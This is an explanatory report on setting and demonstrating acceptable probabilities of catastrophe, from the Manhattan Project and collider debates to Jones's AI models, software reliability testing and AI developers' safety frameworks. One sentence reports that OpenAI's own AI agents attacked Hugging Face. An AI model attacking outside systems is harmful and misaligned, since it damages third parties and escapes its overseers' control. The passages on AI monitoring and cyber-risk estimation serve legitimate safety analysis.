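The best-known threshold for a global catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off a chain reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, went to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders.

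In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly* that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt this account:

- Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.
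- Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. He said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible.
- The classified report on the question by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller contains no probability. It calculated that the burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain.
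- The number changes in retelling. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless. If so, the figure is evidence of the risk one senior scientist would accept in wartime, but not of how likely the catastrophe was. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

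Bethe's certainty may have grown with time. *Time* quoted him telling a Senate committee, after his work on the bomb, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than impossible. Before the first test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured this in the 1950s and found that the nuclei fuse even less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

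Buck's account also leaves unclear whether the limit of three in a million applied to each test. The risks of similar tests can't simply be added together, because whether an explosion would ignite the air depended on the same physics every time. If the first explosion didn't ignite it, an identical second one almost certainly wouldn't either, so 500 similar tests at three in a million each would not add up to a 0.15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Larger bombs raised the question again, because they might create conditions that the first test had not.

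### The collider debate

In 1999 some members of the public worried that RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, could destroy the Earth by smashing gold nuclei together. In the most discussed scenario, a collision would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it into more of the same until nothing of the planet was left. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence that did not rely wholly on theory.

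Cosmic rays cause collisions in space similar to those at RHIC. Busza and colleagues reasoned that if such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably not have survived for 4.5 billion years. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars. Each group derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten-year run. The estimates of expected deaths count the 6 billion people then alive.

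| Bound for the ten-year run | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues bounded the probability of catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so at their bound of 1 in 50 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one.

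In a world of 6 billion people, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that if nobody would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, nobody should accept 1 in 50 million as a sufficient bound, because people are usually averse to risk and a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent certain loss. Alvaro de Rujula, one of the physicists assessing the risk, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

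De Rujula was right that the bounds are not estimates. The true chance may be zero, and the expected number of deaths would then be zero too. But Dar and colleagues had presented their bound as reassuring in itself, and a bound can reassure only people who would accept a risk that high. Busza and colleagues later withdrew their comments about safety margins. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that they explicitly declined to say what bound would be acceptable and conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the bounds. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. By Kent's account, officials had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version of their paper.

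Kent proposed a limit far below 1 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. He started from the waste rule's figure of 1 in a million per year and assumed that the accident would kill about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the world's population of 6 billion gives roughly 10⁻¹⁵.

Kent's result depends heavily on which rule he scales up. The group most exposed to a waste site may contain a few people or a few hundred, and with 300 people the limit would be 60 times looser. The NRC's cancer objective allows 0.2 deaths a year around a reactor with 100,000 neighbours, which would scale to about 1 in 30 billion per year, some 30,000 times looser than Kent's figure. His criticism of the collider bounds holds even under this looser limit, because Dar's main bound, averaged over ten years, was 1 in 500 million per year.

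### Asteroids as a yardstick

Some people involved in the collider decisions suggested an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 100 million years. Humanity might survive such an impact, so Kent puts the natural risk of extinction from these impacts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Dar's main bound lies between these figures, so whether it passes depends on how likely such an impact is to cause extinction.

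In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman uses the same comparison for nuclear deterrence. He would accept a 1 in 100 million chance per year that deterrence fails and a major nuclear war follows. He estimates the actual chance at on the order of 1 per cent per year, a million times higher. At that rate, a child born today would have a 57 per cent chance of experiencing a nuclear war during an 85-year life. Even if his estimate were too high by a factor of a thousand, the risk would still be far above his limit.

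The table shows what several yardsticks would permit if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people.

| Yardstick | Permitted chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the British band for individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Bottom of the British band | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Hellman's acceptable level | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| British line for large accidents, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
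| Kent's limit | 1 in a million billion | 0.000008 |

Kent finds the asteroid test unconvincing. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die naturally. Astronomers are also studying ways to deflect asteroids, which suggests that people do not accept even the natural risk if they can reduce it.

### Jones's models of AI

None of these yardsticks considers what people would gain by taking the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how high a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for AI that made everyone much richer. In his simple model, which uses illustrative figures, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

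Suppose using an AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of death. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the gain, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the loss and the gain are then equal.

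How long people in the model use the AI depends on γ, a parameter for how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction and becoming 55 times richer if they survived. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. They would stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they would not use the AI at all at either value of γ.

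Jones's second model compares a single gamble, taken when people adopt the AI, with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble would be worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

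When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to well-being. On the model's scale, death is zero, an American's well-being today is 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Trading a certain 6 for a chance of 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of death is below one in seven, or 14 per cent. Ordinary growth would provide some of the gain without that risk, which lowers the acceptable level to 7.1 per cent.

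Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than money does, because they offset the risk of death directly. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years, which raises the acceptable risk to more than one in four even if γ is 3.

These results don't show that a 4 or 29 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable in practice. Jones notes that safety research might lower the risk, so waiting could be better than adopting the AI now or rejecting it. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, because in the second case humanity continues.

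In his 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk, assuming that people will develop AI anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main example, he assumes that the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Without counting future generations, the best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national output every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them.

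The model's recommended spending is zero in some cases where the risk is low or hard to reduce. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 0.1 per cent risk would justify no spending, even though it amounts to 8 million expected deaths worldwide. The model assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove only a quarter of the risk, and it doesn't include any especially cheap measures that could be taken first. If a few inexpensive precautions could remove a tenth of the risk, they would be worth buying even where the recommended spending is zero.

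### Consent, irreversibility and people not yet born

Irreversibility is the most serious problem for Starr's version of the comparison method, which relies on society's ability to correct its mistakes. A society can't correct its own extinction, and no one would be left to record what balance of risks and benefits had been acceptable. Irreversibility also matters for cost-benefit analysis, because delaying a technology loses some years of its benefits, whereas extinction loses everything.

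A risk to the whole world can't be compared with skiing or climbing, because no one can opt out of it. Lack of consent doesn't make every risk unacceptable, since drivers and factories also endanger people who never agreed to it. But those people can usually vote for the government that sets the limits, as the residents of Canvey Island could, while most people exposed to a global risk have no vote in the country that takes it. Kent argues that societies should agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in the result. That would be fairer than leaving the choice to the physicists who want to run the experiment, but it still wouldn't mean that everyone had consented.

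Counting people not yet born could make the limit far stricter. Kent supposes that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, with lifespans of a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times as many as are alive now, and tightens his limit to 10⁻²² per year. On the same assumptions, a 1 in a million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 billion lives.

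However, future people would also share the benefits of a technology. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because many future people would live longer. Counting future people therefore does not always favour caution, and the result can depend on speculative benefits centuries from now.

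Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Using that analysis to set the acceptable level of risk avoids the hardest disputes about future lives, but it may allow more risk than future people would want.

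Comparing expected deaths can still show that a risk is too high. If a government would not let a factory cause 120 expected deaths for a given benefit, it has no good reason to let a laboratory cause as many for the same benefit by endangering everyone. But a risk of extinction could pass this comparison and still be too high, because the deaths are only part of what would be lost.

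## Showing that a very low probability has been reached

Setting a limit of 1 in a billion achieves little unless somebody can show that a technology meets it. Tests can confirm only fairly modest limits, so engineers usually support lower ones with an argument, which may be wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a manufacturer runs n trials of a device and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is p per trial, the expected number of failures is pn, so the Poisson formula puts the chance of such a clean record at about exp(−pn). The manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below p if a device that failed with probability p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

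n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for rates, with hours in place of trials. Showing that a device fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which 10,000 units running continuously would accumulate in 34 years. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the rule to some of the targets from other industries.

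| Target | Clean record needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| One death per 10 million hours, for automated cars in Europe | 30 million hours | 5 years, with 1,500 robotaxis operating 4,000 hours a year |
| Core damage once per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 68 years, with 440 reactors |
| One catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 200 years, with 5,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year |
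| One nuclear detonation per million weapons exposed to accidents | 3 million exposures | 750,000 years, at four exposures a year |

Safe devices can also fail a test of this length. A device exactly at the limit the manufacturer wants to prove would fail three times on average, and one that is ten times safer still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of no failures, a device has to be about 60 times safer than the limit.

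### Testing software and cars

Software that controls aircraft has to meet some of the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

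Testers can try to save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Each fault takes longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

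Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test ten inputs a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes about 16 months instead of a million years. This could help with an emergency shutdown system, but flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe about a program that has not yet failed. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

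A change to the software can void all this evidence, because the tests were run on the old version. A fix can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one by any amount. Testers then need another long run without failures to show that the fix did no harm. In some large programs that have been fixed many times, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Using the same program in new conditions also weakens the evidence, since tests give evidence only about the kinds of input they included.

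Automated cars have the same problem, though the probabilities are less extreme. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculates how far the cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It assumes a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

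| What the test should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is below the human rate, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 500 years |
| The injury rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody is injured in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |

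The third row allows a 20 per cent chance that the test misses the improvement. A larger fleet would shorten the test. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But the company would already be exposing the public to the risk it is trying to measure, and it would have to avoid significant software changes for all 14 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure the injury rate much sooner, but a car that injures fewer people does not necessarily kill fewer.

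### Multiplying safeguards

Engineers can claim much lower figures by combining safeguards, as the designers of nuclear weapons did. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that do the same job, with a voting device that follows the majority. Each program fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the chance that two fail on the same input is about 3 in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers can confirm each program's failure rate with 3 million inputs, which takes about five weeks at that rate.

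Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100, so the calculation has almost no value. Testing the combined system doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, there would be about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is 1 in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably include no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent when the system was over 300 times as likely to fail as they thought.

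Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the premise that independently written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions, all written from the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions were fairly reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers have debated the experiment's credibility, but Butler and Finelli report that others confirmed its conclusion.

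Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same input because the teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the input is likely to be hard and another program may fail on it too. Suppose no program ever fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and each program fails one time in ten on the other 1 per cent. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but here they would do so on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. A developer who uses one AI model to check another's work would have the same problem if both models found the same cases difficult.

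Separate versions still help, since failing together on one input in 10,000 is ten times better than failing on one in 1,000. But the experiments provide little evidence about very reliable programs, because Knight and Leveson could measure joint failures only in programs that failed fairly often. With programs that almost never fail, researchers would observe no joint failures within a human lifetime, so they could neither confirm nor refute independence. An engineer who multiplies failure probabilities to claim 1 in a billion is therefore assuming independence that nobody can test at that level.

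### The chance that the argument is wrong

This weakness affects every calculation of a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory may be mistaken, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made an error in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

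P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe then depends on how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
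|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

In the middle row, the true risk is 1,000 times the calculated one, and making the calculated figure smaller would barely change the true risk. The second part of the formula sets a lower limit on the probability that people can reasonably believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The chance of a mistake in an argument about new physics is vastly greater than that.

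The floor is hard to calculate because a flawed argument doesn't make a catastrophe likely. Teller's group, for example, overestimated how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which made their argument more cautious. Nobody has a good method for estimating what would happen if an argument were wrong in some unknown way. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observe that a mistake in a mathematical proof that a program is correct leaves the program's failure rate completely unknown. The objection therefore shows that a figure such as 1 in a billion is not credible on its own, but not what the right figure is.

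A second argument that rests on different premises can support a lower probability than one argument alone. This is why the physicists who assessed the RHIC collider looked at the survival of the Moon as well as at theory. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million.

A record without failures also helps, if the technology can be tested safely. Suppose engineers calculate that a device fails once in a billion hours, their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the device has run for 100,000 hours without failing. A flaw that caused a failure every 1,000 hours would almost certainly have shown up, while a flaw that caused one every billion hours would hardly matter. The worst case is a flaw that causes one failure per 100,000 hours, which has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout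 the test. It would add 1/1,000 × 0.37 × 1/100,000, or about 4 in a billion per hour. At worst, the device is about five times as dangerous as the engineers calculated, and establishing this took 100,000 hours of testing instead of 3 billion.

The 1 in 1,000 is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which an observer who starts with no opinion about a design method, and has seen it succeed n times in a row, puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore justify only 92 per cent confidence, and 99.9 per cent would take 998 successes.

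### Estimates of the risk from AI

AI developers can test a model's capabilities but cannot run trials of the catastrophes they want to prevent. Some researchers have therefore turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry uses for the same reason. Analysts break an accident into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results.

The NRC published the first systematic study of this kind for reactors in 1975. Critics attacked its figures, and the NRC partly disowned them in 1979. But the study had found that most of the risk came from combinations of seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island followed that pattern. The method can evidently find weak points even when its estimates of total risk are unreliable.

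*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the use of such methods for advanced AI is still limited. It cites Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who proposed ways of identifying and analysing AI risks, and Campos and colleagues, who proposed a framework for managing them. Both groups adapted practices from nuclear power and aviation.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has gone further and built nine models of cyber attacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as

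number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and spreading from one computer to others. SaferAI first estimated each factor for attackers without AI. It then asked experts how the factors would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find.

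Nine cybersecurity experts estimated all the values in one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. SaferAI also tried using language models in place of the experts. The language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were lower.

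The estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every problem in both sets. The uncertainty range also widened, because the experts had evidence about existing systems but had to guess about future ones. The model's results also suggested where defences matter most. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining extra permissions on a computer than at spreading to other computers, but with the AI of late 2025 they were more likely to fail at spreading.

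SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents and advises against using the estimates directly for decisions. The models assume that defenders do not improve as attackers do. They also treat the factors as independent, although attackers would probably make more attempts if attacks became more profitable.

Independence also affects the range of uncertainty. Suppose a model multiplies five factors, and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 either way. If the experts are too optimistic about all five factors, the errors don't cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

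Analysts could instead ask experts directly for the total yearly damage. Experts find it easier to answer narrow questions about each step, and separate answers show which step causes a disagreement. But an expert who estimates the total can allow for things the model leaves out, such as governments stepping in once the damage becomes severe. Experts may also agree on every step but disagree with how the model combines them, and the model's single result would hide that disagreement. Asking both ways would at least show how much the two estimates differ.

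Cyber attacks are a relatively easy case because they happen often and leave records. SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is taking a more qualitative approach to the danger that people lose control of AI systems.

### What a target can require instead

A regulator can limit how reliable a safeguard is assumed to be, whatever its maker claims. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a figure of 1 in 10 million had to add a different kind of safeguard that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The two safeguards must still fail independently, but each failure rate is high enough to check by testing.

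Aviation regulators instead left software errors out of the calculation. The certification guidance of the time required good engineering practice rather than a figure, because no method of estimating these errors was reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini object that if passengers need a limit of 1 in a billion, it should cover design faults too. Good practice probably makes software safer, but nobody knows by how much. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce the risk.

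Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that change as evidence accumulates, starting with pilot studies and regular safety reviews. With a gradual introduction, fewer units are in service when a hidden fault causes its first accident, and the operator can stop the rest, although the fault is no less likely to cause an accident eventually. This works for cars, but not for a catastrophe so large that even the first one is unacceptable.

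For such a catastrophe, a regulator can limit use according to the accident rate that the evidence supports, rather than the rate the developer calculates. Suppose the regulator permits 0.01 expected accidents a year. A claimed rate of one accident per billion hours would allow 10 million hours of operation a year. If the developer's evidence supports only one per 100,000 hours, it would be allowed 1,000 hours, and better evidence would be as valuable to it as a safer product.

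## What AI developers and laws state today

AI developers and lawmakers often use a number to define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but they describe how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be only in words. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set no numerical limit, such as one catastrophe in 10,000 years, nor do California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

Frontier AI safety policies cover the most capable general-purpose AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more have since joined them. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The policies later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

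### How capability thresholds work

Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. To set one, a company starts from a catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered virus, and works out what help an attacker would need from an AI model. It then tests whether new models can provide that help. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model.

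OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can help people with only basic technical training create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

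OpenAI applied the framework to hacking in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not "rule out" critical abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

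The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level, but it did not specify how much risk could remain with them in place. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. The rating would have been the same if OpenAI had released the model to everyone.

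Two equally capable models reach the same capability threshold, but their risks can differ because risk also depends on who uses them. Suppose one user in 10,000 would attempt an attack. The expected number of attackers is 0.002 if 20 people have access to a model and 20,000 if 200 million do.

The same ability can also reduce risk. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Such a model's effect on the likelihood of a catastrophe depends partly on whether defenders repair the flaws before attackers find them, which a capability test cannot measure.

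### Why developers prefer them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compares types of safety threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The simplest is a compute threshold, which limits or flags models by how much computing power was used to train them. Compute is easy to measure, but this threshold may miss dangerous small models and catch harmless large ones. The most direct is a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do. The Forum considers risk thresholds hard to apply to AI because there is little historical data, models may fail in new ways, and their effects depend on how people use them.

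The Forum supports capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are more closely related to harm than computing power is and easier to check than a probability. It also supports outcome thresholds, which specify an intolerable result and the ways someone might use a model to cause it. The developer then tests whether its model would make one of those scenarios possible.

Risk is hard to estimate, which is a good reason not to rely on a single calculated figure but a weaker reason to have no figure at all. A company still has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, and that decision involves a judgement about probability even if nobody writes it down. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that developers should use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds.

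In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible. The thresholds often leave out conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. A particular safeguard is then harder to justify, because the developer has not tied it to a specific accident or attack. Capability thresholds also work poorly for harms that tests of a model's performance don't reveal, such as violations of people's rights. The review lists how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harm as an open problem. It classes this problem as a conflict with established risk management rather than a failure to apply agreed methods.

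### The company policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 defines catastrophic risk in words, as the risk of the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For each capability threshold, it describes what a developer should be able to argue. For example, once a model can help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

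This standard limits an increase in probability, but Anthropic does not say how large an increase counts as significant. Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 without the model. One reader might accept a rise to 1.1 in 1,000 and another a rise to 2 in 1,000, which adds ten times as much risk.

Anthropic uses numbers for some capabilities. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. These thresholds define when a model becomes dangerous, but the companies have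 no figures for how much danger they will accept.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy turns the strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. If Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors in developing a highly capable model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has the lead.

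OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The definition covers both an attack that kills 2,000 people and one that kills all 8 billion, and OpenAI's framework applies the same wording to each. Britain's line for chemical accidents, extended that far, would require the second attack to be 4 million times rarer than the first.

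An internal group advises on whether the safeguards for each deployment are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The group must be "confident" to recommend deployment, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not give a number for this, such as 90 or 99 per cent. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch criticised the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance, and argued that this made the framework a weak commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has since begun to replace the framework. In the breach, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

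Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its laboratory Google DeepMind, requires the company to bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level". For misuse, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often related events have happened. These are the right inputs for a risk estimate, but Google does not say how to combine them or what result would be too high. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

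Google treats a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. In 2026 Google added a lower set of levels to catch significant risks that appear earlier. But models just below a level could together add a substantial risk, and the framework does not require Google to total their risks.

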